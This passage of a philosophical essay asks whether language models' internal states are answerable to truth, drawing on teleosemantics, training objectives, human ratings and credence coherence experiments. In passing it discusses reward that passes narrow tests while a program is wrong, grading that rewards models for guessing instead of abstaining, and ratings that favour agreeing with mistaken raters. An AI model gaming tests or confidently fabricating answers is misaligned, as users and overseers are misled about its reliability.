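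Shea therefore allows a system to acquire functions directly during its own lifetime. In his theory, a "task function" is an outcome that meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. It must also have produced the outcome in the past with consequences that help explain why it still does so, which can happen in three ways:

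- natural selection favoured systems that produced the outcome;
- the system learned from feedback to produce it;
- the outcome helped an individual organism survive.

Intentional design can take the place of such a history, but the function then comes from the designer's purposes. Shea sets this case aside because he wants to explain content that doesn't depend on anyone else's mind. Wu similarly requires that an error be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just something an observer judges to be a failure.

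Shea illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a line. One part, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another part holds a fixed value, t, for the location of a power source. The machine calculates

δ = t − r

and keeps moving until δ is zero. It reaches the power source from many starting points and recharges there, which is why it is still running. Its successes depend on the correlation between r and its position, so r represents position. If noise disturbs r and the machine stops in the wrong place, r has misrepresented where it is.

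This suggests an answer to the problem about the classifier. If the classifier learned from feedback to sort horses from other animals, the feature's correlation with horses explains the classifier's successes, while its firing for five dimly lit cows explains only some of the failures. The feature therefore means "horse", and it was wrong five times. If the feedback had also rewarded the classifier for putting those cows with the horses, the feature would mean something else.

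Shea deliberately limits this theory to states simpler than beliefs. A state could have the function of tracking horses, and misrepresent a cow as a horse, without being a belief.

### Swampman and the accidental network

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman would go to Davidson's house, greet his friends and talk about philosophy. But he has no history of selection, so on most versions of teleosemantics his states have no functions and no contents. This implies that he could not even mistakenly think the house was his, which many people find absurd.

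The same problem arises for networks. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained language model. Both networks would give the same answer to every question. If both output that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a state in the trained network might be mistaken, but on a purely historical theory, no state in the accidental network could be mistaken. An ordinary copy of a model is different, because its weights result from the original's training.

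Defenders of teleosemantics have two main replies. One is that intuition is a poor guide to the nature of things we don't yet understand. In 1700, people might have called some other liquid "water" if it looked and tasted the same, and they would have been wrong. The other is that apparent design can mislead us. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a duplicate of his old car, exact except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level of fuel. Nobody designed the needle to measure anything, so the gauge isn't broken, though its resemblance to the original makes us inclined to say it is.

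The gauge example is persuasive, but Swampman is harder to dismiss because he may be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that already looks like a state with content. Some who hold that content depends on history reply that consciousness does too. The accidental network is an easier case for them, at least if one doubts that language models are conscious.

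Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first, because nothing he does yet counts as success or failure. Once Swampman starts learning from feedback and surviving because of what he does, his states can soon acquire content. Landau and Keren conclude that lacking an evolutionary history need not prevent artificial systems from having representations.

This is reasonable for trained networks, which have a history of learning. It may not help the accidental network if its weights stay fixed, because the network could then run for years without learning anything, and it isn't an organism that survives because of its outputs. Users might keep it because its answers were useful, but then its function would seem to come from their purposes. Anyone who is sure that the accidental network could be mistaken on its first day has good reason to look for an account that doesn't depend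 on history.

### Error as bad prediction

A reader commenting on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposes that a concept is just a label, and that only the predictions people make from it can be right or wrong. Suppose someone sees a shape outside at night, and her "horse" neurons fire. If she confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, she was wrong. If she thought the torch was equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches, perhaps the neurons meant "horse or cow at night" all along.

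On this view, history doesn't matter, so a network that arose by accident could be mistaken as soon as it made a prediction. The view also gives researchers something to test, since they can change a feature and see which predictions change. And it allows that people can be right or wrong about things that never affected anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

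But good predictions can come from false beliefs. Astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth could predict eclipses quite well. A true belief can also lead to a bad prediction when it is combined with a false one. Someone who correctly identifies a horse but thinks horses are afraid of carrots will be surprised when the horse eats one. Her bad prediction shows that something she believes is false, but not which belief.

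The proposal also doesn't explain what makes the prediction itself wrong. Expecting a horse has content too, so we can ask again whether that content is "horse" or "horse or cow". The account could rest on predictions that are compared directly with the next input, as a language model's probabilities are compared with the actual next token during training, but a mismatch is a failure only if the probabilities are supposed to match the text. If they are supposed to match because training adjusted the model to make them do so, the account depends on function and history after all. It also implies that the model's states are answerable to prediction, which is what the argument against belief in language models claims. Steve is inclined to agree, and compares a language model that outputs a falsehood about the world to Wikipedia, whose errors misrepresent things only through its readers.

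### Whether functional standards are norms

Defenders of teleosemantics generally agree with Papineau that no "ought" follows from a function alone, so a heart that doesn't pump hasn't violated any obligation. Shea treats both function and the contents of simple states as purely descriptive. This avoids Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is", but it may seem to leave out the norm that philosophers wanted to explain.

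A system can perform its function successfully without benefiting from it. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain. Pressing the lever becomes one of the rat's task functions, although it does nothing to keep the rat alive. Functions can also change. The ancestors of penguins flew, but a penguin that can't fly isn't defective, because selection long ago stopped favouring forelimbs suited to flight.

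Answerability to truth requires only that being false count as a failure, and a functional standard can meet this condition. If a norm has to give someone a reason to do something, functional standards are not norms, but answerability to truth does not require norms of that kind. The standard also does not depend on an observer's preferences, because it is set by the history of selection or learning, which is a matter of fact.

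It is less clear that the failure is always a failure to be true. A nervous animal may do best by fleeing at the slightest rustle, even if nine alarms in ten are false. The mechanism that produces them is then working as selection shaped it to work. Millikan can reply that each false alarm still fails to correspond to a predator, and that fleeing helped the animal's ancestors only when a predator was there.

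Tyler Burge, writing in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), thinks this reply misidentifies the source of the standard. He holds that there are natural norms, which apply to a perceptual system whether or not anyone accepts or could follow them. Like a functional standard, a natural norm imposes no duty on an animal. But Burge does not think biological function explains the norm of accuracy, because selection favours what is useful, and an inaccurate perception can be useful. If he is right, natural selection could explain why an animal has its perceptual states, but something else would have to explain why an inaccurate one is a failure.

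## Whether training makes truth the standard for a model's states

Training, like natural selection, keeps what is useful, so Burge's doubt about biological function applies to training too. During pre-training, a state is useful if it helps lower the loss on the next token. Hofweber and colleagues argue from this that pre-trained models don't have beliefs. They grant that some of a model's states represent the world, and that it may contain a world model, a representation of the world the text came from and of the people who wrote it.

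1. A pre-trained model is supposed to give each token a probability that matches the training text.
2. Its internal states are supposed to help it do so.
3. So a state is defective if it makes the probabilities worse, and only then.
4. A false state need not make the probabilities worse.
5. So falsity alone does not make a state defective, and none of the model's states is a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues support the fourth step by pointing out that an inaccurate world model may be simpler than an accurate one, and so better for learning the text. Suppose the training text consisted entirely of directions for walking around towns. A world model with a flat earth would predict this text as well as one with a round earth and would be simpler, so it would do everything it was supposed to do despite being false.

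The third step is the weak one. A state that is supposed to help with prediction fails when it makes predictions worse, but it may also fail in other ways.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Some earlier writers argued against attributing beliefs to language models by denying that the models could track the truth at all. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without any reference to meaning. Shanahan wrote in 2022 that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the word sequences it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a system can track the truth as a means to another goal. Telling true statements from false ones could well help a model predict text.

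Levinstein and Herrmann compare the model with an investor who cares only about her returns. She still has beliefs about how firms will perform, because she needs them to make money. Evolution is a similar case. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce, so selection for reproduction can favour true beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that it always does, and they cite Smead's work on situations where misperceiving the payoffs is an evolutionary advantage, as well as several philosophers' models of when an organism should not bother to learn from its environment. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

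This is a good reply to Bender and Shanahan, but it doesn't answer Hofweber and colleagues' argument, since they already allow that true representations will usually help. A state tracks the truth if it tends to change with the facts, and it can do that without being answerable to truth. A bookmaker who wants to balance his bets will usually offer odds that track the horses' chances, because many of his customers know something about horses. But when a sentimental favourite attracts a lot of money, he offers much shorter odds on it than its chances justify, and those are the odds he wants because they help balance his bets.

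The investor is a less helpful comparison because she already has beliefs. If she wrongly believes that a firm is sound and makes money from it anyway, her belief is still false and still a bad one. Her interest in profit doesn't explain why it is bad, so the example can't show how a false state could be a failure in a system trained only to predict.

### Functions that serve other functions

The comparison with evolution suggests a better objection to the third step. Hearts evolved because they helped animals reproduce, but their function is still to pump blood. If the heart of an animal too old to breed stops pumping, it has failed, even though the animal would have had no more offspring anyway. Similarly, a state in a language model might have the function of registering how things are because doing so helps the model predict text. If so, the state fails when it is false, even if the model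 still predicts the text well.

The analogy shows that serving prediction doesn't rule out having truth as a standard, but it doesn't show that any state has this standard. Pumping is the heart's function because it is how hearts helped animals reproduce. Similarly, to identify a state's function, we need to know how it helped lower the model's loss. It might have helped by matching the facts, or by matching what people write about them.

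Board games are the most promising case. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a system that learns only from text could have states about anything outside language. The title adapts a problem that Stevan Harnad raised about older AI systems. Someone who knew no Chinese could hardly learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics and set two conditions:

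- the state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain;
- evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information.

They argue, more tentatively than for fine-tuned models, that predicting text may be enough to meet both conditions where strict rules govern the text. One example is the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. The position on the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking it helps the network predict the next move, and representing a square wrongly tends to make its predictions worse. Legality doesn't depend on any player's opinion about the board, so there is no such opinion for the network's state to track instead. One can still object that the "board" is only a pattern in the lists of moves, but even then the state has a standard of correctness separate from whether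 a particular prediction succeeds.

Most factual text is different, because it reaches the page through someone's beliefs. A person who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney", whatever the capital is. Ignoring slips and lies, we can put this as

P(words | writer's beliefs, facts) = P(words | writer's beliefs)

For most text, once we know what the writer believes, knowing the facts as well doesn't help us predict her words. There are exceptions, such as a machine's temperature log.

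However, a model has to predict millions of writers, and the facts are often the reason they agree. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest studying a model's latent variables, which are quantities it doesn't observe directly but uses to predict. For example, someone predicting a series of coin tosses may estimate the coin's bias. Similarly, a single state for the course of a river could help a model predict thousands of descriptions by people who have seen it. This is the best case for extending the heart analogy to ordinary facts. Perhaps training built a general mechanism for storing facts and kept it because most of what it stored was true.

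### Where truth and text come apart

Widespread misconceptions are a test of this suggestion. Nobody could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye, but many people think otherwise. Suppose that when the training text says whether the Wall is visible or invisible from the Moon, it says "visible" four times out of five. If q is the probability that a model gives to "visible", and 1 − q the probability it gives to "invisible", its average loss is

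L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when q, the probability the model gives to "visible", is 0.8. A model that set q at only 0.01 would be much closer to the truth, but its loss would be about 3.69. Training would therefore push it towards the popular error.

The model may still contain a state that registers the truth. An astronomer's article and a pub quiz usually differ in style, and a model that can tell them apart will do better by predicting "invisible" in one and "visible" in the other. It might do this by representing both that the Wall is invisible and which writers get this wrong, or by representing only what each kind of writer tends to say. Both can produce the same probabilities, in which case the loss is the same for both, though one may be easier to learn. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents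 that match no human concept. A state might track some mixture of a claim's popularity and the style of the texts that make it, which would be neither the truth nor anyone's opinion.

Suppose that a model does represent the Wall as visible. A defender of the heart analogy can say that the general mechanism for storing facts has failed here, much as a beaver's false alarm fails although alarms are useful on the whole. But a false alarm doesn't help the beavers, whereas the model's false state lowered the loss by matching the writers' mistake. If the model had represented the Wall as invisible and predicted accordingly, the loss would have been higher, and training would have changed that state. The classifier that confused horses with dimly lit cows also differs from the model, because its response to the cows explained only its failures. Agreement with the text explains why training kept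 all of the model's states that represent facts, including the misconceptions, while truth explains only why it kept most of them.

The heart analogy shows that the third step fails as a general principle, but it falls well short of showing that pre-trained models have ordinary beliefs. The analogy works best for text that the facts shape directly, rather than through someone's opinion. For most of history, geography and science, a state's function is more likely to be to match what people write than to match the facts.

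*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also uses teleosemantics but goes further, arguing that current models have serious difficulty meeting the condition about selection. It concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, roughly how often pieces of text occur together. This conclusion fits the Great Wall example but is less convincing for Othello, where a network can predict games that were not in its training data because it tracks the board position.

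Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that learning through other people's words doesn't by itself cut a system off from the world. People learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments, and their beliefs are still about quarks and cities. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise treats it as a serious empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent real things. But a system can have an indirect link to quarks without having truth about quarks as its standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière also acknowledge that text-only models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on such links.

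### Human ratings

Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning can make truth part of the standard for a model's internal states, even though pre-training doesn't. If raters reward truthful answers, training can select states because they help the model answer truthfully. The standard from pre-training still applies, so the state that represents the Great Wall as visible may meet that standard but fail the standard of truth. This doesn't rule out calling it a belief, since a state can have more than one standard.

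Coelho Mollo and Millière also treat fine-tuning as their most straightforward case. They argue that when training selects states for producing accurate answers, success depends on how the world is. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says they face the difficulty of showing that a model's functions concern things in the world. It reports that they suggest fine-tuning requires the model to align its outputs with the state of the world, and that a model may also acquire functions of this kind during a conversation, from the text it is given.

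The obvious objection is that the reward depends on what raters believe. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that a language model derives its connection with the world from its raters. On this view, teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and it loses that credibility when selection is for adequate language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model through training text and ratings. Hofweber and colleagues mention the same worry but leave it open.

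Suppose that raters score answers to 100 questions and share a mistaken view on 10 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win their approval 90 times, while a model that always gave the answer they believed would win it 100 times. Where the raters are mistaken, the ratings favour agreement with them over truth, just as the loss favoured agreement with the writers. Raters who look things up will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes will have the same effect.

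A child who learns from her parents that whales are fish has a false belief, even though she has learnt exactly what they taught her. Someone might argue that a model trained by people who make mistakes can have false beliefs in the same way. But the child doesn't depend on her parents alone. She can see and touch things, she has evolved ways of learning about them, and what she learns has consequences for her whether or not her parents approve. If her beliefs are answerable to truth for any of these reasons, the comparison doesn't show that the same is true of a model that people correct only by rating its answers.

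A stronger reply appeals to the purpose of the ratings. If developers tell raters to reward true answers, a rater who rewards a false one has made a mistake. Perhaps a state that helped produce the false answer has failed too, because the ratings were meant to reward truth. This provides a standard of truth, but the standard comes from the developers' intentions, as a dictionary entry's standard comes from its editors. Showing that the model's own history sets the standard would take a further argument.

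The argument has another gap, because raters judge answers, not internal states. A state can help produce a true answer without being supposed to be true. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by assuming that it is rational. If a model represents this assumption while working through the proof, the representation is false but helps produce a true conclusion. Selecting states because they contribute to truthfulness therefore doesn't make truth the standard for each of them.

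Whether truth is the standard for a state also depends on why the state survives fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states which help to produce true answers persist because they carry useful information. But a model may have learnt about a small river in Siberia during pre-training without any rater ever asking about it. The state that carries this information then persists only because nothing changed it. It might have a derived function if ratings favoured a general mechanism for retrieving facts and reporting them truthfully, but nothing in its own history makes truth its standard.

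Even if fine-tuning does everything Coelho Mollo and Millière claim, it gives a model representations, which need not be beliefs. In 2023 they stressed that they were not claiming that models know what they mean or have any conception of truth. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their 2026 summary of the argument, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers, such as those that hold a machine at a set temperature, to guide successful behaviour, and asks how models differ. Teleosemantics allows very simple things to misrepresent, so a defender can accept that a controller's state misrepresents the temperature when it is wrong. But it would be much stranger to say that the controller believes the machine is cold.

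### Cameras and carefully chosen text

Hofweber and colleagues' second proposal is to connect the model to the world through perception. Camera images could affect its internal states much as seeing affects ours. If perception is generally accurate, or at least has the function of being accurate, states that respond to it properly could be beliefs. They add that the model might be connected only to how things appear to the camera, though a similar question arises about human perception.

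Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for having states about the world. A model that takes in images may have learnt only to represent patterns of pixels. They make a similar point about attaching a language model to a robot to translate spoken commands into motor instructions, since another part of the system moves the robot. The test is whether training selected the model's states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, come closer to meeting it because their training combines images and language with the robot's own movements. If such a model represents a cup as being on the left when it is on the right, the robot will probably miss it, regardless of where people believe the cup is.

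This avoids the problem with raters, but only for things the robot deals with. Its states about the location of cups might be answerable to truth while its states about Australian cities still have the function of matching text.

The third proposal is to pre-train the model on text that developers have chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

But suppose that two teams train identical networks on the same text, in the same order and from the same starting weights. One team checked every sentence, while the other didn't check the text and was lucky that it was so accurate. Every adjustment to the weights is the same, so the trained models are identical. On Hofweber and colleagues' proposal, only the first team's model would have states that are supposed to be true, and only because of what its developers meant to do. If a misprint in the text names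 Sydney as the capital of Australia and both models learn it, the first team has reason to be annoyed with its model, but nothing in the training made the error count as a failure in either model.

### Answers that a computer can check

Training on problems in mathematics and programming can remove the rater's opinion from the reward. Suppose a model has to find two factors of 8,051, neither of them 1, and outputs 83 and 97. A short program multiplies them, gets 8,051 and rewards the answer. The model would receive this reward even if everyone involved in the training thought that 8,051 was prime. Because the reward depends on the arithmetic, this kind of training ties success to truth more closely than human ratings can.

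How closely the reward tracks truth depends on how answers are checked. Many mathematics problems come with a stored answer, and if the person who wrote it made a mistake, training will reward the same mistake. Programs usually have to pass a set of tests. Suppose a model must write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests cover only the years from 2019 to 2024. A program that counts every year divisible by four will pass them all, even though it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. The reward then depends on correctness only in the cases the tests cover.

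Checking only the final answer also leaves the steps before it unchecked. Someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. A checker that looks only at the answer would reward it. The method would do badly over many problems. For example, cancelling the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Training on a wide range of problems therefore tends to favour sound steps, because bad methods don't reliably produce true answers. A program that checks every line of a formal proof is stricter, but it still accepts a proof that begins with a false supposition and correctly refutes it.

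When a model works with tools, training may reward the larger system that includes both. An agent might misremember where a file is, search the disk and still complete the task. If the search regularly corrects the model's mistakes, training does less to favour accuracy in the model itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has representational content, and their candidates include the base model, a planning module and the whole loop of using tools over time.

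Training on answers that a program can check gives the strongest reason so far to think that training can make truth the standard for some of a model's states. But such answers cover a narrow range of subjects, and no program can check an answer about what caused the First World War. Truth might become the standard for states about other subjects too if this training strengthens a general ability to work out what is true and report it, because new states could then inherit their function from that ability. If it strengthens only techniques for mathematics and programming, the model's states about history will have the same standard as before.

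### An argument from the structure of language models

Hernandez Flowerman divides views about belief into three kinds. Some deny that belief has any norms. "Mere constitutivist" views allow that it may have one, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativist views, as Hernandez Flowerman uses the term, hold that belief has a norm in some stronger sense. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either of the last two kinds of view is correct, the structure of language models rules out their having beliefs or intentions.

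The argument is conditional, so someone who agrees with Papineau that there are no norms of belief can accept it and still think that models have beliefs. For everyone else, it conflicts with Hofweber and colleagues' view. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually leaves its architecture unchanged. If the obstacle is the architecture, training for truthfulness would not remove it.

Which of them is right depends on what the norm requires. If it is a prescription that a believer must be able to understand and follow, a system's structure could well prevent the norm from applying to it, and rewarding true answers might not help. But if the norm is only that a false belief counts as a failure, a history of selection might be enough, and the factoring example shows how training could provide one.

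The claim about mere constitutivist views is harder to defend because a trivial norm requires so little of a believer. On a purely conceptual reading, it requires only that anyone who ascribes a belief be ready to call it incorrect if it is false. People can easily do that with a model that represents the Great Wall as visible from the Moon. If the model's structure still prevents this representation from being a belief, belief must require something else that the model lacks, and the norm does little to explain why the model has no beliefs.

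## Degrees of belief, accuracy scores and coherence

If someone is fairly confident that it will rain and it stays dry, it is not obvious that she believed anything false. Her credence in rain might have been 0.7, and a number is neither true nor false. To apply a norm of truth to credences, philosophers usually say that the ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one, and that a credence is worse the further it is from the ideal. A credence is then answerable to truth if this distance makes it worse regardless of its consequences.

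The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, squares the distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A credence of 0.7 in rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score for several propositions is the sum of the squares.

Accuracy in this sense is different from calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives rain a probability of 0.3, and similarly for her other forecasts. If it rains on three days in ten, she could be calibrated by forecasting 0.3 every day. Her average Brier score would then be 0.21, while a forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 0. Calibration is also a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't show whether any one of them was a failure.

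### Reading a credence from a model's answers

A language model computes probabilities for tokens, while credences concern propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way of getting from one to the other. The simplest idea is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and take the probability of "yes" as its credence in p. This gives too low a number, because the model might also agree with "indeed" or "sure". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the assenting answers, A(p), and of all the dissenting ones, D(p). Some probability will still go to answers that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject, so they use the ratio

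cr(p) = A(p) / (A(p) + D(p))

Suppose p is the proposition that a certain bridge opened before 1900. When asked whether p is true, a model assents with probability 0.42 and dissents with probability 0.18. The remaining 0.40 goes to other answers, such as a request to specify the bridge. The model's credence in p is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7. When asked whether the bridge did *not* open before 1900, it assents with probability 0.36 and dissents with probability 0.24, so its credence in not-p is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.24) = 0.6.

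These credences add up to 1.3, though exactly one of the two propositions is true. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this. Defining the credence in not-p as 1 minus the credence in p would have made this kind of incoherence impossible. They also exclude answers like "I am sure that p" from the assenting answers, so that researchers can check separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

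### The argument for coherence

The model would do better with credences of 0.55 and 0.45, whenever the bridge opened.

| Credences in p and not-p | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

Subtracting half of the excess 0.3 from each old credence gives the better ones. If two such credences add up to 1 + e, this correction always lowers the score by e²/2, which is 0.045 here.

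James Joyce proved a general version of this in 1998. If someone's credences break the axioms of probability, there are coherent credences, meaning ones that obey the axioms, that have a lower Brier score however things turn out. If the credences are already coherent, no alternative has a lower score in every case. Joyce's argument for coherence combines this result with Dominance, a principle from decision theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* states it, one should not choose an action if another would be better in every possible state of the world.

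The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. If we add up the plain distances instead of their squares, both pairs of credences score 0.9 if p is true and 1.1 if it is false, and no coherent pair is more accurate in both cases than credences of 0.7 and 0.6. But plain distance is a poor measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone whose credence is 0.7 would expect a better score from reporting 1. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, she expects to do best by reporting exactly 0.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, strictly proper rules are now the most common assumption in arguments of this kind.

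Like Savage's axioms, coherence doesn't require anyone to be right. Complete confidence in the wrong answer about the bridge is coherent and gets the worst possible score, 2. The argument gives a system a reason to be coherent only if the system is supposed to be accurate. A novelist who imagines the bridge opening in 1880 in one chapter and in 1950 in another may have made the plot inconsistent, but her imaginings aren't faulty just because others would have been closer to the truth.

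### What pre-training scores

The pre-training loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so in the Great Wall example it was lowest when the model's probability for "visible" was four in five, the share of texts containing that claim. But the rule scores forecasts of tokens, and forecasting the next token well can require incoherent credences.

Suppose the training text often contains both questions about the bridge, always followed by "yes" or "no". Suppose also that 70 per cent of writers answer "yes" to the positive question and 60 per cent answer "yes" to the negative one, perhaps because people like to agree. The combined loss on the two answers is lowest, at about 1.28, when the model's probabilities for "yes" are 0.7 and 0.6. At 0.55 and 0.45 the loss is about 1.38. Moving from the first pair to the second would make the credences more accurate whatever the facts are, but it would make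 the predictions worse, so training discourages it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence do not in general apply to pre-trained models, but they think these norms do apply to a model that fine-tuning has given the aim of truthfulness.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why low loss tends to produce one kind of calibration. The explanation concerns all the pieces of text to which a model gives more than some fixed probability. If their total probability were higher or lower than their share of the training text, scaling it down or up would reduce the loss, so training should remove most of the difference. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 fit this explanation. The pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

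Multiple-choice questions are a favourable case in which matching the text comes close to matching the truth, because the token "B" is also an answer, and texts that include answers to such questions presumably tend to give the right ones. But if an answer key were wrong, a model could be well calibrated about the text and badly calibrated about the facts.

Calibration about text can even require a model to make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that models which predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend this result and illustrate it with birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps to estimate how many never appear. A model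 that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict text badly, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Fine-tuning could in principle correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is c, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. In one trial, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

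They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and the expected score for answering is

c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9

This is above zero only if c is more than 0.9, so a model that is less confident scores higher by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' explanation depends on developers tuning their models to do well on the benchmarks, which is plausible because the scores are so prominent.

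Right-or-wrong grading also causes trouble for the assent formula. Suppose that "yes" has a 70 per cent chance of being the right answer, and a model outputs "yes" with probability q and otherwise "no". Its expected score is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q is 1. A person who was 70 per cent sure and had to answer would also say "yes" every time. After enough training of this kind, the formula would give the model a credence close to 1, even if only 70 per cent of such answers were right. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning made GPT-4's calibration worse. Grading by correct answers ties a model's success to truth, but it doesn't reward accurate credences.

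### Experiments on coherence

If a model trained on incoherent text gives incoherent answers, it may be reasoning badly, or it may have accurately learned what the text says. Hofweber and colleagues point out that experiments on ordinary models can't separate these explanations, because nobody can check trillions of words for consistency. For *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on text they had generated.

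The text described 100,000 facts about people and things in a partly invented world. Ten short sentences covered each fact, and at least six of them stated it correctly. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone studied was evidence about her occupation. Hase and colleagues could then calculate what a Bayesian agent, which updates its credences by the rules of probability, would conclude from the same sentences.

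The model memorised more than 90 per cent of the facts, but its probabilities were not coherent. The probabilities it gave to a statement and to its negation should have added up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average. Some of this gap may come from the training text, in which the simple statements were noisy but the labels on negated sentences were always right. Even a model that reproduced the text perfectly could therefore have shown a gap. The tests for "and" and "or" are less informative, because they assume that the two statements are independent.

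Next, Hase and colleagues edited the model's weights to change single facts, such as where a person had studied. The model learnt the new fact every time. But when the Bayesian agent also changed its answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation, the edited model gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. It often didn't rate the edited sentence as true. The model's probability of completing a sentence with a given answer should have equalled its probability of calling the finished sentence true, but the two differed by 0.40 on average before the edits and by 0.52 afterwards. The edits seem to have changed how the model completed a sentence without producing much that resembles a change of belief.

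The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was. But the experiment used one text with one pattern of noise, so it can't show how a model's coherence would change if the text were more or less consistent.

More recent studies test much larger models but don't control their training data. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at the model's odds. In one case, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A gambler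 who bet on each narrow range and against the combined one would make about 1.1 per cent of the total stake whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 per cent of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, and average Brier scores for a single forecast fell between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, although some of them may have seen the stock returns in training.

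In further tests, the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked for them. Adding a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made the forecasts much less coherent. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in one conversation instead of 14 separate ones. Chance variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 per cent of the answers were the same in all five repetitions.

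One explanation is that the model has coherent credences but needs to consider related questions together to express them. Another is that the model just makes its numbers add up when the questions appear together, which takes arithmetic but no settled opinion about the stock. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the probabilities from the joint question also predict the model's behavior in later conversations, such as which bets it accepts.

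*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. If the chance of snow is 0.5, and a train has a 0.8 chance of being late in snow and a 0.1 chance otherwise, then its overall chance of being late must be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of a model's reasoning, but it was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. Users can therefore treat incoherence as a warning, but this doesn't show that the models are supposed to be accurate.

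### Credences and what a model is disposed to say

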